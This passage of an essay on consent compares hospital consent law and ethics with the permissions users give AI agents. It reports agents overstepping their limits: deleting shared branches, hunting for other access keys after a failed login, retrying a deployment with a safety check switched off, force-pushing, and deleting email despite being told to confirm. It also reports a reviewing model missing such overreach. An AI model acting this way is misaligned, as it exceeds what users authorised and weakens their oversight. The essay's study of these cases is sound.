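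The sceptic answers that examining an unconscious patient so that a student can practise isn't care, because the student learns something and the patient gets no benefit. A woman who is happy for students to help treat her may not want them to practise on her while she is unconscious. She also can't notice what is happening and refuse. A short explanation or an outstretched arm is enough for a blood draw because the patient can do both.

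Federal officials largely agreed with this view in April 2024, when CMS revised its model consent form and its guidance on hospital consent policies to cover whether students will perform examinations or invasive procedures for training. Its examples include breast, pelvic, prostate and rectal examinations. The agency accepts that students have to learn these skills but calls the patient's permission "an essential part of the informed consent process". The American Hospital Association's *CMS updates informed consent guidance for hospitals* (2024) quotes a letter in which officials told teaching hospitals and medical schools at the same time that patients have a right to refuse sensitive examinations done for teaching.

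It is hard to say how often medical students have examined patients without permission. For *Medical Student Experiences with Pelvic Exams Under Anesthesia*, Reddy (2024) searched three databases for studies of what students had seen and done, and found 227 articles, only six of which were suitable for analysis.

Asking senior doctors may not settle the matter either. In a Portuguese survey, *Informed Consent in Clinical Training*, 81 percent of teachers said that teachers always ask patients before letting students be present, but only 28 percent of students said so. A student's presence is a much smaller imposition than an examination, but the survey suggests that the people responsible for asking can overestimate how often they do it. 83 percent of the students also said that teachers asked with the students already in the room, where many patients would find it awkward to say no.

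In *Navigating Intimate Physical Examination*, doctors training in obstetrics and gynecology reported that some patients became uneasy and declined when students seemed unsure of themselves. These doctors had also helped students examine patients under general anesthesia with the patients' consent. So students can learn this way with permission, and a hospital has no good reason to assume how a patient would answer.

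### A urine test for the police

Maternity patients at the Medical University of South Carolina in Charleston signed fairly exact consent forms, so vague wording, which a defender might blame for the trouble so far, is a weaker explanation here. According to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2002), the clinic's form authorized doctors to carry out tests and added that the patient consented to "testing for drugs if deemed advisable" in the doctor's professional judgment.

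In the autumn of 1989 the hospital began testing some maternity patients' urine for cocaine under a policy its staff had developed with the police and the local prosecutor. The policy required testing for any patient who met one of nine criteria. At first, a woman who tested positive when she gave birth faced arrest as soon as she was well enough. Later versions of the policy let her avoid arrest by completing drug treatment. Police arrested Lori Griffin as she left the hospital after treatment for premature labor, and she spent three weeks in jail, until her baby was born.

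Ten patients sued, and a jury found that they had consented. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against the city. It held that a state hospital conducts an unreasonable search if it tests a patient without her consent to get evidence of a crime for the police. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that these patients had not consented, and sent that question back to the lower court.

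The Fourth Circuit then held that no rational jury could have found that the women gave informed consent to tests for police purposes. For most of them, no evidence showed that they knew why the hospital was testing them. The court also found too little evidence that they had submitted voluntarily. It made exceptions for one woman whose own urine the hospital had apparently never tested, and for another who might not have been tested under the policy.

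Griffin signed her consent form in June 1989, months before the policy began, so she could not have been agreeing to it. The hospital did not change the form's wording afterwards. Another patient, Laverne Singleton, signed while she was in active labor.

This is probably the sceptic's best case, because the form named the test that staff carried out. Giving a urine sample is among the most routine parts of hospital care, and the sample would have been the same if only her doctor had seen the result. The U.S. Supreme Court observed that a typical patient reasonably expects a hospital not to share her results with people outside medicine unless she agrees. She would naturally have taken the form's mention of possible drug tests to mean that doctors would use the results to treat her.

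Justice Scalia disagreed, writing that nobody had taken the urine by force and that the Constitution does not protect people whose confidants pass on what they were told. He called abuse of trust "a sneaky and ungentlemanly thing" but thought that information obtained through it was still given by consent. He may be right about what the Constitution forbids the police to do, but his view is hard to accept as a general account of consent, because it would let anyone who obtained something for one purpose use it for any other.

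### Purpose and objection

These cases suggest two tests for an act that a broad permission does not clearly include. The act passes the purpose test if it served the purpose the person agreed to, and the objection test if she would not have objected if asked beforehand.

Both tests are necessary. Mason thought that removing his patient's womb was good for her health, so on a generous reading he stayed within the purpose of treating her, but she would certainly have objected. A teaching examination fails the purpose test even if the woman would gladly have said yes. The Charleston arrangement fails both tests. Theresa Joseph, one of the women there, stayed away from prenatal care after seeing a television announcement about the policy because she was afraid of being arrested. An ordinary blood draw for a patient's own treatment passes both tests, so they still allow most routine care.

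The purpose test depends on how broadly someone describes the purpose. The Charleston hospital said it was protecting mothers and babies, and the trial judge had accepted that the goal was treatment rather than arrest. The majority of the U.S. Supreme Court looked instead at the immediate objective of producing evidence for the police. Justice Kennedy agreed with the result but objected that the immediate purpose of almost any search is to obtain evidence. If a doctor may state the purpose as "health", nearly any procedure serves it. It would be fairer to use the purpose the patient herself would have given, which for Dolly Rogers would have been to have her appendix out.

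The objection test has a similar weakness, because the answer depends on what the imagined question includes. Singleton told a nurse that she had agreed to a urine test because she thought she was clean. She would have said yes if asked only whether doctors could test her urine, but she might well have refused if asked whether they could give a positive result to the police. The imagined question therefore has to mention whatever would have mattered to her.

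A more serious problem is that the person judging whether the patient would object is usually the one who wants to go ahead. The judges in Louisiana could infer what the patient cared about from years of fertility treatment, but most patients leave no such record. If a doctor could proceed whenever a patient probably wouldn't mind, a good guess would replace consent. So a likely objection is a strong reason to think that a broad permission doesn't cover an act, but the lack of one can't supply a permission that the patient never gave. A doctor who is unsure should ask the patient when possible.

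### When an agent reads too much into an instruction

The agent that tried to delete branches on a shared server after a request to "clean up old branches" was in roughly Mason's position. Deleting them served the purpose of tidying up, but the user could easily have objected, since colleagues might still need them. Anthropic describes several other cases, adapted from its log of incidents inside the company:

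| The task | What the agent did | Why the user might object |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel "my job", a program running on shared computers | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | The job might belong to someone else |
| Finish a task after a login fails | Searched through files for other access keys | The keys might be meant for a different task |
| Find the fault in a script | Prepared to post the script on an outside website | The script might be confidential |
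| Put a new version of some software into use | Tried again with a safety check switched off | A fault could affect systems that other people share |

Most of these actions plausibly served the user's goal, so the purpose test would catch few of them. We have to rely mainly on the objection test, as with Mason. The access keys are closer to Charleston, because someone had stored them for one purpose and the agent was looking for a way to use them for another.

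Anthropic's rule that an agent's own choices are unauthorized is close to the sceptic's view. Under this rule, an action isn't authorized just because it relates to what the user wants, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. Taken literally, though, the rule would stop an agent from doing almost anything, because the agent chooses nearly every step itself, including which file to open first. Anthropic exempts file reading and edits inside the project, so even a company with a sceptical rule relies on broad permission for the harmless steps.

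The rule is also hard to apply. In one kind of mistake, the reviewing model took a user's instruction to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program) as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared record of the work. In another, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one. The company comments that "one approval isn't a pattern." The Illinois judges made much the same point about Mr. Davis, whose permission for one operation did not extend to the next.

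The 17 percent miss rate at launch is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 actions. Even if those were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. But Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic thinks the result is a large improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably a step backward for anyone who was carefully checking every action.

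The mistakes do not show that broad permission is always empty, because in each one the user had authorized something. A careful reader could have seen that the permission did not cover what the agent did. But the mistakes do support the sceptic's worry about who interprets the permission, and hospital staff can misread a signed consent form in the same way.

### Narrower permissions instead of more questions

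Defenders of broad permission reply that these abuses are a reason to permit narrower classes of acts, not to ask before every act. The reply is strong. Pratt and Mason each needed to raise one more subject with their patients. The Louisiana judges remarked that surgeons could nearly always protect themselves by "an exceedingly easy and simple procedure" before operating. Also asking permission for each blood pressure reading would not have helped any of these patients.

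*Consent in the ED*, in Emergency Physicians Monthly, gives an example of how to narrow a form. It suggests adding a line about "simple, bedside, minimal-risk procedures", such as stitching a cut, to the form that patients sign on arrival. The doctor would still discuss the procedure and its risks and make sure the patient is willing, but would not need another signature. A poorly defined class can also require formal consent too often. The writer describes one hospital's policy that defined a procedure partly by the use of a needle, which staff could read as requiring formal consent for an ordinary injection into a muscle.

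Similarly, the user with the old branches could have told the agent to delete any branch on her own machine whose work was already in the main version, and to list the branches on the shared server without changing them. This instruction takes little more effort to write than "clean up old branches", and it leaves much less for the agent or the reviewing model to interpret.

A narrower description of the act is not always enough. The Charleston form named drug tests, but it failed because it left out what the tests were for and who would see the results. Permission for an agent to read a user's mail can leave out the same things. Narrowing can also mean removing an act from general consent altogether. The sceptics prevailed on teaching examinations, which CMS put on the form a patient signs for her operation, next to the name of the procedure, rather than among the general terms she signs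 at admission.

Narrow classes also help only with acts that somebody foresaw. Mason testified that he had not expected to remove Dolly Rogers's womb, so no list drawn up that day would have mentioned it. A permission therefore needs a default for unforeseen acts, and the safest is to ask again before doing anything outside the list. Mason would have had to wait until his patient woke up, which could have meant a second operation. An agent can usually stop and ask much more easily, because most files will still be there when it gets an answer.

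## The view that professional rules, not consent, make routine care acceptable

On this view, a patient's signature is not enough to make a medical act acceptable. Defenders and sceptics of broad permission disagree about how much a signature covers, but both assume that it is what makes the act acceptable. Suppose a hospital hired an untrained man to take blood from anyone who signed a form naming him and describing exactly what he would do. This would be wrong even though the patients' consent would be more specific than any admission form. In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls informed consent "one tip of the ethical iceberg" and lists practices we may reject even when everyone has consented, including medical practice by unqualified people, unnecessarily risky treatment, and surgery without a medical purpose.

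The professional duties of staff help explain why a patient can sensibly sign a page that tells her almost nothing. Henry Ford Health's treatment clause does not promise that the needle will be clean, that the person drawing her blood has done it before, or that staff will take only as much blood as the laboratory needs. The patient doesn't have to negotiate any of this, because staff owe it to her whether or not she signs. It would be reckless to sign the same two pages if doing so released staff from those duties.

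This answers part of the sceptic's complaint. A vague consent form is dangerous when the hospital can decide what it means, but much less so when outside rules limit what staff may do. The rules don't make consent unnecessary, though, since even the most careful nurse has to stop if a competent patient pulls her arm away. A more defensible version of the view is that professional duties make it safe for a patient to agree to a blood draw without knowing much detail, but she still decides whether to have it.

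### Setting one duty aside and keeping the rest

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, treat consent as a waiver. People ordinarily have duties not to touch, cut or spy on one another, and someone who consents sets aside particular duties in a limited way. A patient who holds out her arm for a blood sample waives the nurse's duty not to pierce her skin, but only for that sample, and the nurse must still use a clean needle, answer her questions honestly and keep the result confidential.

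*Contentment is not consent*, an article on the liberty of disabled people, describes the same structure in law. Consent is a legal power: a person can change what others may lawfully do just by communicating a decision. The same surgical incision is a battery if the patient has not agreed to it and lawful if they have. Only someone with the capacity to decide has this power.

The waiver account explains what went wrong in Charleston. The women who signed the form waived, at most, the hospital's duty not to test their urine for drugs, but not its duty to keep the results from the police. On this account, a form needs the most detail where staff will depart from what patients normally expect. *Consent as a compositional act*, a paper on keeping and using data, draws a similar conclusion. Henry Ford's form fits this pattern, perhaps by accident. It is brief about treatment and exact about photographs,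 valuables and some HIV tests.

A waiver also doesn't automatically extend beyond what the person agreed to. O'Neill points out that people consent to an act under some description, and can accept one description without accepting another that follows from it. At Alder Hey Hospital in the United Kingdom, some parents agreed to have tissue removed and later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill thinks their objection was logically sound, even though organs consist of tissue.

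Taken strictly, her point also counts against general consent, because a patient who agrees to "routine tests" may not know which tests those are. Longer forms would not solve the problem, since anyone can add more detail to a description. O'Neill thinks the purpose of consent is to give patients reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. She would therefore give them a modest amount of accurate information and easy ways to get more and to change their minds. In a passage reproduced in Testing Treatments' *Rethinking informed consent*, Manson and O'Neill hope to see consent requirements "reformed and reduced".

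### Fair terms instead of full understanding

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of informed consent. In the first, which they call autonomous authorization, a person understands a proposal and freely permits it. In the second, the consent satisfies an institution's rules. A rushed signature at the admission desk may satisfy the hospital's rules but fall short of autonomous authorization.

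Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, reject autonomous authorization as the test of valid consent. The director of PRIM&R, a research-ethics organization, sets out their argument in *From the Director: Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*. The argument starts with people in clinical trials, who often mistakenly believe that doctors are choosing a treatment to suit them when a fixed protocol determines it. If valid consent required substantial understanding, this mistake would invalidate their consent and make much research unethical. Most people who hold the traditional theory don't accept that conclusion in practice.

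Miller and Wertheimer compare two trials in which some patients with depression make this mistake. In one, researchers randomly assign each patient to one of two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits, and explain this clearly. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful to turn away a patient who wants to join, since she has little to lose from her mistake. In the other trial, some patients get an experimental drug and the rest get a placebo. The mistake does invalidate consent in this trial, because a patient may not realize that she might get no active treatment.

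They conclude that consent is valid when the terms are fair, and that how much someone has to understand depends on what she could lose. The terms also have to be fair to the researchers, who need to know when they can rely on a person's consent and have a limited ability to check what she has understood. The same reasoning could reasonably apply to a nurse with 20 patients to see before breakfast.

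Even in low-risk studies, Miller and Wertheimer expect researchers to make an honest effort to explain the study in plain language, and they require other protections, such as regular ethics review of the risks. They can accept weaker understanding partly because someone else has already checked whether the study is reasonable. PRIM&R's director is not convinced and argues that people should always know they are in a study, however low the risk, because a study aims at general knowledge and not at their own care. That seems right, and it applies to hospitals too. A patient who lets a student draw an extra tube of blood for practice misunderstands something important if she thinks her doctor needs it.

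In *Two Models of Informed Consent* (2022), Jansen argues that clinical care and research need different models. Her example is Ellen, a patient who is willing to have a routine procedure but doesn't want to learn about it, though she has had a fair chance to. Jansen suggests that in ordinary medicine the duty to disclose could be a duty of fairness, which a doctor meets by giving the patient access to the information, whether or not she reads or listens to it. She then imagines a trial participant with the same attitude. If a researcher who knows this woman is uninformed should not enroll her, a requirement of autonomous authorization explains why, but a duty to give her a fair chance to learn does not.

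So the account Miller and Wertheimer developed for research may suit routine care better than it suits research. A doctor is supposed to act for the patient, while a researcher also wants something from her. An AI agent could resemble either one. A user who lets an agent tidy her files is in roughly Ellen's position, but if the company also wants to use her session to improve its product, it should make sure she knows.

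### What a signature does for a blood draw

Dickert, Eyal and colleagues (2017), in *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research*, list seven functions of consent and point out that other measures can serve some of them. They wrote about research, but their list can be applied to a routine blood draw:

| Function | What the admission form contributes | What else serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Mentions tests in general | The nurse says what she is about to do and why |
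| Control and authorization | Authorizes a class of acts | The patient holds out her arm or pulls it away |
| Fit with the patient's values | Very little | Staff ask about objections, though most patients have none |
| Protecting her welfare | Very little | Training, clean equipment, a question about past fainting |
| Public trust | Shows that the hospital asks | Competent care and honesty about mistakes |
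| Meeting regulations | Supplies the signature, where a rule requires one | Other records |
| Professional integrity | Reminds staff that they need permission | Supervision and professional discipline |

The signature on a consent form contributes little to the patient's safety. It is most useful as a record and as a general authorization that the patient confirms or withdraws at the bedside. Patients would be much worse off in a hospital that improved its form but stopped training its nurses than in one that neglected the form but kept up the training.

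But Dickert and colleagues don't conclude that good rules can replace asking. They discuss a British trial in which doctors gave people having heart attacks one of two standard blood-thinning drugs, chosen at random within minutes of arrival. The doctors did not ask for consent beforehand because they thought the patients could not make an informed decision in time. Dickert and colleagues agree that these patients could not properly authorize taking part, but they think doctors could have briefly mentioned the trial and let them refuse, which would have given them some control.

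Control, meaning the ability to refuse, is different from authorization. A young child can refuse to take part in a study but cannot authorize it, and an adult who doesn't understand a blood test can still refuse the needle. Professional rules can make up for much of what is missing from the adult's authorization, but they cannot replace her ability to refuse.

Pokharel and colleagues describe a loss of control and autonomy among hospital patients whose blood was tested without their explicit consent, even though the nurses and laboratory staff presumably knew how to do the tests. The researchers suggest telling patients on arrival which tests and drug changes to expect, getting their consent, and giving them regular chances to ask questions. A hospital could do this without adding a separate consent form for each blood draw.

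*The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, a reply to Dickert and colleagues, calls it puzzling that they leave respect for autonomy off their list. It says that control, fit with a person's values and protection of her interests are arguably all ways of protecting her autonomy. The criticism is partly fair. Splitting consent into functions makes it easy to see which ones a hospital can serve by other means, but it can also make the patient's decision look like one safeguard among seven.

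### What stands behind a nurse, and behind an agent

If professional duties make vague permission safe, a user who gives an agent vague permission needs to know what comparable protection she has. A patient having blood taken can rely on the nurse's training, a known technique, a standard of care and records, and she has someone to hold liable.

A nurse learns to draw blood under supervision, and the hospital can check that she did. Developers also train and test agents before releasing them, and some publish the results, as Anthropic did for its reviewing model. In 2026, however, a user has no equivalent of a nursing license to look for, and she can predict little from a good average score about how an agent will handle her own mailbox. When the developer replaces the model, she may have to learn again how the agent behaves.

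The technique for a blood draw is also well settled. The nurse checks the patient's name, ties a band around the arm, cleans the skin, inserts the needle and labels the tube before leaving the bedside. Each step guards against a familiar mistake. Some agent actions, such as running a code-formatting tool, are just as predictable. But an agent decides the order of its actions as it goes, so two runs of the same task can differ, and nobody can check the sequence in advance.

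If a nurse carelessly injures a nerve, the patient's signed consent does not excuse her, and a court can compare what she did with what a competent nurse would have done. The nearest equivalent for agents is the rules that companies write for their own products, such as OpenAI's requirement that a model ask before going beyond its scope. These rules are useful, but each company can change the ones it wrote. There is not yet much settled practice for what a competent agent does when a login fails and another access key is in a nearby file.

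Agents do much better on records. The program that runs an agent can log every command and its result, which is more detail than a hospital chart gives about a blood draw, and version control lets the user reverse many edits. But a log is only useful if somebody reads it. A doctor reads a potassium result because she needs it to choose a dose, but few users will read 2,000 log entries about a job that seems to have gone well.

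A patient can sue the hospital over a careless blood draw, and the nurse can lose her license. An agent has no license and no money to pay damages. The user, the company that built the model and the company that sold the product may blame one another, and software contracts often limit what a customer can recover. One of them may have to pay, but the user can't easily tell which when she gives permission.

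These gaps matter more for some actions than for others. A user who lets an agent edit files with saved versions relies mainly on that record, which already exists. If she lets it run any command, she has much weaker protection, because she relies on its judgment and on someone to pay for any damage. A patient can safely waive one duty because the nurse is still bound by many others, so the same vague wording would leave an agent far freer than a nurse.

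### The law of agency and a $12 insurance policy

The law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf in commerce, may be a better model for many AI agent tasks than medicine is. In this law, the agent is a person, such as a broker or an employee, who acts for a principal. The agent may do what the principal has told her to do, and also what is necessary or incidental to the principal's aims, as she reasonably understands them. For example, an assistant sent to drive a car home from another city may buy fuel without being told to.

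The agent also owes the principal loyalty and reasonable care, and must follow lawful instructions and pass on what the principal would want to know. Like medicine, agency law combines a broad permission with duties that remain in force.

An agent can sometimes ask the principal to release her from such a duty, but only under certain conditions. *The fiduciary obligation of the physician-researcher in phase IV trials* reports the legal scholar Frankel's view that most duties owed by people in positions of trust are defaults that the two sides can agree to change. Whoever owes the duty must first warn the other person that she will have to look after her own interests in this transaction, and give her the information she needs to decide. The other person must also have the legal capacity to bargain. A sentence deep in a software contract would be very unlikely to meet those conditions.

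Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel, and the agent adds $12 travel insurance at checkout. Under agency law, we would first look at her instructions. If she told the agent to avoid extras, it had no authority to buy the insurance. If she said nothing about extras, the insurance was unnecessary unless the tour company or the country required it.

It is harder to say whether the insurance was incidental. Many people buy it with a ticket, and $12 is a small part of the trip's cost, but many others decline it, and she may already have cover through a credit card. If she had insured her last five trips, a human assistant could reasonably think she wanted the same again. Without such a history, the assistant would mostly be guessing. Having $12 left in the budget wouldn't help much, because a spending limit doesn't show what she wants to buy.

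The duty of loyalty could matter more than the price. If the company behind the AI agent earned a commission on each policy, the user would have reason to complain even if the policy suited her. But if she saw the charge in the morning and decided to keep the policy, agency law could treat her decision as approval after the fact.

The medical standard is stricter. A nurse taking blood for a potassium test might fill a second tube for a useful test that nobody has mentioned. The second test would benefit the patient and burden her very little, but it is a different test, and a good nurse would tell her about it first. By the same standard, the AI agent should say that insurance is available for $12, explain briefly what it covers and let the user decide. The agent can put the question next to the final price, so answering it would take the user a few seconds.

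Medical law and agency law differ mainly in who bears the risk of a reasonable mistake. A human agent who reasonably misunderstands what her principal wants may still have had authority to act. Keith Mason acted in good faith when he removed Dolly Rogers's womb, but he still had to pay her. The medical rule makes sense because money cannot restore a womb. Agency law's tolerance seems reasonable for a cheap policy that the user can cancel, and few people would want an assistant to ask them about every bus fare.

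Even so, an AI agent should not get the full benefit of that tolerance yet. Agency law can be generous to a human assistant because she owes duties of her own and can be held liable for breaching them. Software can't owe duties or be held liable, so a person or a company would have to take on those duties for it. "Incidental" is also easy to interpret too broadly. An agent looking for another access key after a failed login could treat the search as incidental to finishing the job, and Anthropic's reviewing model has already accepted roughly similar excuses. For now, it would be better to reserve the category for small, reversible steps that most users would expect, and to have the agent ask before making purchases the user never mentioned.

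### When good rules replace the question

An account that rests mainly on professional rules seems to invite paternalism. A hospital with skilled nurses, strict rules and a useful test might decide that it no longer needs to ask for consent. It could then take blood from a patient who would rather be left alone, on the grounds that the terms are fair and the test is good for her.

Nir Eyal's entry on informed consent in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who refuses a safe, beneficial operation because he has misunderstood a medical fact, when there is no time to correct him. Doctors still may not strap him to the bed and operate. Eyal also raises the possibility that algorithms or language models will reliably predict which refused treatments patients would have been glad to have. A company could make the same claim about its agents' users, and it might often be right,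 but correctly predicting that a user would consent is not the same as obtaining consent.

O'Neill denies that her account leads back to paternalism, because patients who can get more information and withdraw their consent at any time have, in effect, a veto over what staff do. Professional rules set the minimum standard for any act the patient allows, but they don't let staff do anything she refuses. This answer works well for daily blood draws, since the patient can always refuse the next one, but it is weaker for acts that nobody can reverse. O'Neill concedes that she could not have her appendix put back, and a user likewise cannot veto an email her agent has already sent.

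*Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts O'Neill's criticism of the usual appeals to autonomy but finds her own, more modest purpose for consent inadequate. Eyal gives a supporting case. If a doctor explains a treatment well but then discovers that the patient has misunderstood a crucial risk, the doctor should explain again, because the patient is about to make a decision without knowing what it involves. A duty to avoid deception and coercion can't fully explain why, since nobody has deceived or coerced the patient.

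The rules for a blood draw come largely from courts, regulators and the professions, and they protect even patients who have never heard of them. In contrast, the company that sells an AI agent writes many of the agent's rules itself. A user who relies on those rules has to trust the seller more than a patient has to trust a hospital, so she has good reason to set some limits of her own before the agent starts.

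## The view that people should choose in advance what they are asked about

Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem with stored health data. A hospital may keep a patient's blood results for years, and researchers may want them for studies that nobody had thought of when the nurse drew the blood. The patient will get tired of answering if researchers ask her about every study, but if they ask only once, her permission may cover a study she would have refused.

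Ploug and Holm (2015), in *Meta consent*, propose that each person should choose how researchers have to ask. She fills in a short online table of types of data, such as patient records and tissue samples, and types of research, such as public or commercial, and picks one of four answers for each. An agent's user can set standing rules in much the same way:

| Answer | What it means for health data | Nearest standing rule for an agent |
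|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Researchers ask about every new project | Ask before each action of this kind |
| Broad consent | Researchers ask only about projects outside an agreed type | Allow within stated limits, ask outside them |
| Blanket consent | Researchers use the data without asking again | Allow |
| Blanket refusal | Researchers may not use the data | Never |

Suppose a woman lets public universities use her data freely, wants to hear about every study of her genes, and refuses all use by companies. If a company wanted to study her genes, her last two choices would both apply. Ploug and Holm would follow the stricter one, so the company could not use her data.

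Ploug and Holm think that people who receive too many requests start answering out of habit, with little idea of what they are agreeing to. Under meta consent, people can limit the requests to the kinds of research they care about. They could make these choices when they come of age and change them at any time. For those who never choose, Ploug and Holm suggest reminders or a default of broad consent. The default loses much of the advantage of meta consent, because someone who never looked at the options has decided no more than a patient who signs whatever the admission desk hands her.

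*Dynamic consent*, a paper on consent to research with stored samples and data, argues that meta consent should not offer broad consent as an option if broad consent is defective. According to *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, supporters of meta consent answer that broad consent becomes acceptable when participants choose it themselves. This seems right, because someone who picks broad consent over three alternatives has actually decided that she doesn't want to be asked each time.

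In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, Ploug and Holm (2017) invited 1,000 Danish adults to make these choices in a phone app, and 221 did. Half of them finished in less than four and a half minutes, and more than three quarters found the choices easy to understand. Thirty percent wanted to be asked every time about public research, and 62 percent wanted to be asked every time about commercial research. Only 4 percent refused commercial research outright.

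The respondents were somewhat better educated than the average Dane, and people who agree to try such an app may like making these choices more than most people do. The app also only recorded people's choices and sent them no requests, so nobody learned how the 62 percent would have answered when a company asked.

### Whether anyone has to offer the choice

Neil Manson, who developed the waiver account of consent with O'Neill, rejects meta consent for biobanks, which store samples and data for many future studies. In *The biobank consent debate* (2019), he accepts that meta consent would suit people's differing preferences but denies that biobanks therefore owe it to them, just as they would not owe a donor a free laptop because the donor wanted one. He adds that people also disagree about taxes, and that letting everyone choose their own tax system would not settle how much they should pay.

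Manson's practical objection is the time and administrative work involved. If 30,000 donors want to decide about each study, researchers have to wait for 30,000 busy people to click a button. The biobank also has to keep track of each donor's choices and be able to contact those who chose broad consent, since they can change their minds. Manson admits he has no reliable figures for any of this.

His moral argument rests on an example about lending a camera. The owner may insist that a friend call her before using it in the rain. The friend wrongs her if he borrows the camera and ignores the condition, but not if he finds the condition inconvenient and borrows someone else's camera instead. Similarly, a biobank may offer only broad consent, provided it describes the terms honestly, and donors who dislike the terms can refuse.

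Ploug and Holm replied in *The biobank consent debate: why meta consent is still the solution* that Manson's account of the costs was incomplete and that his analogy misrepresented how biobanks work. Manson (2020) repeated in *The case against meta-consent* that meta consent is permissible but burdensome, and that biobanks do no wrong by leaving it out. Ploug and Holm responded in *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* that broad consent goes out of date as research methods, purposes, types of data and oversight change, and that a single national platform would avoid the costs Manson describes.

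Manson is probably right that a biobank does not wrong a donor by making one honest offer. His argument is less convincing for a hospital, because a patient who refuses its terms may go without treatment, while a donor who refuses gives up very little. It also fits AI agents poorly. A biobank asks for something to use in its own research, but an agent is supposed to work for the user, using her mailbox and her money. A program can also store each user's rules easily, and the main burden is the time and thought she puts into writing them.

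The expiry problem also applies to agents. A rule that lets an agent send messages covers more once the user connects the agent to her work account, and a replacement model may use the permission differently. The user therefore must be able to find and change her old rules.

### What users can set

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users control what agents may do. In six, users write permissions in ordinary language. Another five take no rules from the user and instead use her request and other context to predict what she would allow. This saves her effort, but she has not chosen what to allow. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions.

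In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Cowork, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode and in an agent mode that controls a remote browser. They found these products were generally better than the proposals at letting users change permissions, but often gave users a poor choice between constant prompts and a reviewing model they could barely control.

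- The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". But under "Needs approval" it sometimes went ahead without asking, for instance when it created an email draft. Users could not turn this off without cutting off the tool entirely.
- In Cowork, Michael and Roesner found no way within the program to revoke access to a folder for good. If a user reopened an old session, the access was still there.
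- Codex had a clearly labeled setting for automated review, off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session at once.
- ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve anything in advance.
- In ChatGPT's agent mode, they could set no permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail there without asking.

These products change quickly, and Michael and Roesner could not see their internal code, so some of these details may be out of date. The Claude example is still a useful warning. Creating a draft is harmless, and many users would allow it. But a user who chose "Needs approval" had made the kind of decision that meta consent is meant to respect, and the software overrode it because a model treated her request as implying permission.

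### Reusing an approval within limits

"Always allow" is usually far too broad. A user who clicks it to approve a search of her sales folder may also have allowed the same tool to search the rest of her computer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program built to prevent this. ConLeash sits between the agent and its tools and reuses an approval only within limits the user has chosen.

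When the agent wants to search the sales folder, ConLeash offers her several options, such as allowing searches of one file or of the whole folder. It then checks four things about each later action against what she has allowed: what it reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is, and what it changes. ConLeash lets actions within her limits run and prompts her again only for actions outside them. This is close to broad consent in Ploug and Holm's table.

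The user can also write prohibitions in her own words, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". ConLeash translates them into rules that no later approval can override. Even if she later lets the agent search her home folder and send email, the agent cannot compress a private file and mail it to a stranger.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. With ConLeash, 41.9 percent of the agent's tool calls ran without a prompt because the participant had already given an approval that covered them. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3 percent with the ordinary prompt, where the only lasting permission covered the whole tool. They also wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. It could not translate "don't touch my photos",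 which most people would understand, although it leaves unclear whether the agent may view the photos.

So people seem willing to decide future cases in advance if the permission is narrow. The evidence is thin, though. Li and colleagues were testing their own program, they recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of the sixteen participants used agents daily. The 41.9 percent also measures how many interruptions people avoided, not how many unwanted actions they stopped.

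Li and colleagues tested this by replaying 50 real work sessions, in which they identified 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. In one case, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 actions, Claude Code's auto mode caught 6, and an ordinary "Always Allow" caught none. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison puts auto mode at a disadvantage, because they counted departures from earlier approvals, whereas Anthropic designed auto mode to look for dangerous actions.

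ConLeash has two weaknesses that matter for consent. It relies on a language model to describe each action before it applies the rules, so a wrong description can let an action through. It also cannot handle a time limit such as "allow for today", which OpenAI wants every scope to have.

### An experiment with people's own rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with an agent that deleted a researcher's email after she had told it to confirm first. The study tested whether standing rules protect people better than prompts or automated review. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions, as it sorted the inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans.

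The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. All participants saw the same plain descriptions, but they controlled the assistant in different ways:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had automated review. A model had judged the actions before the study, allowing 8 and sending 10 to the participant.
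- 35 people wrote their own rules. Before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

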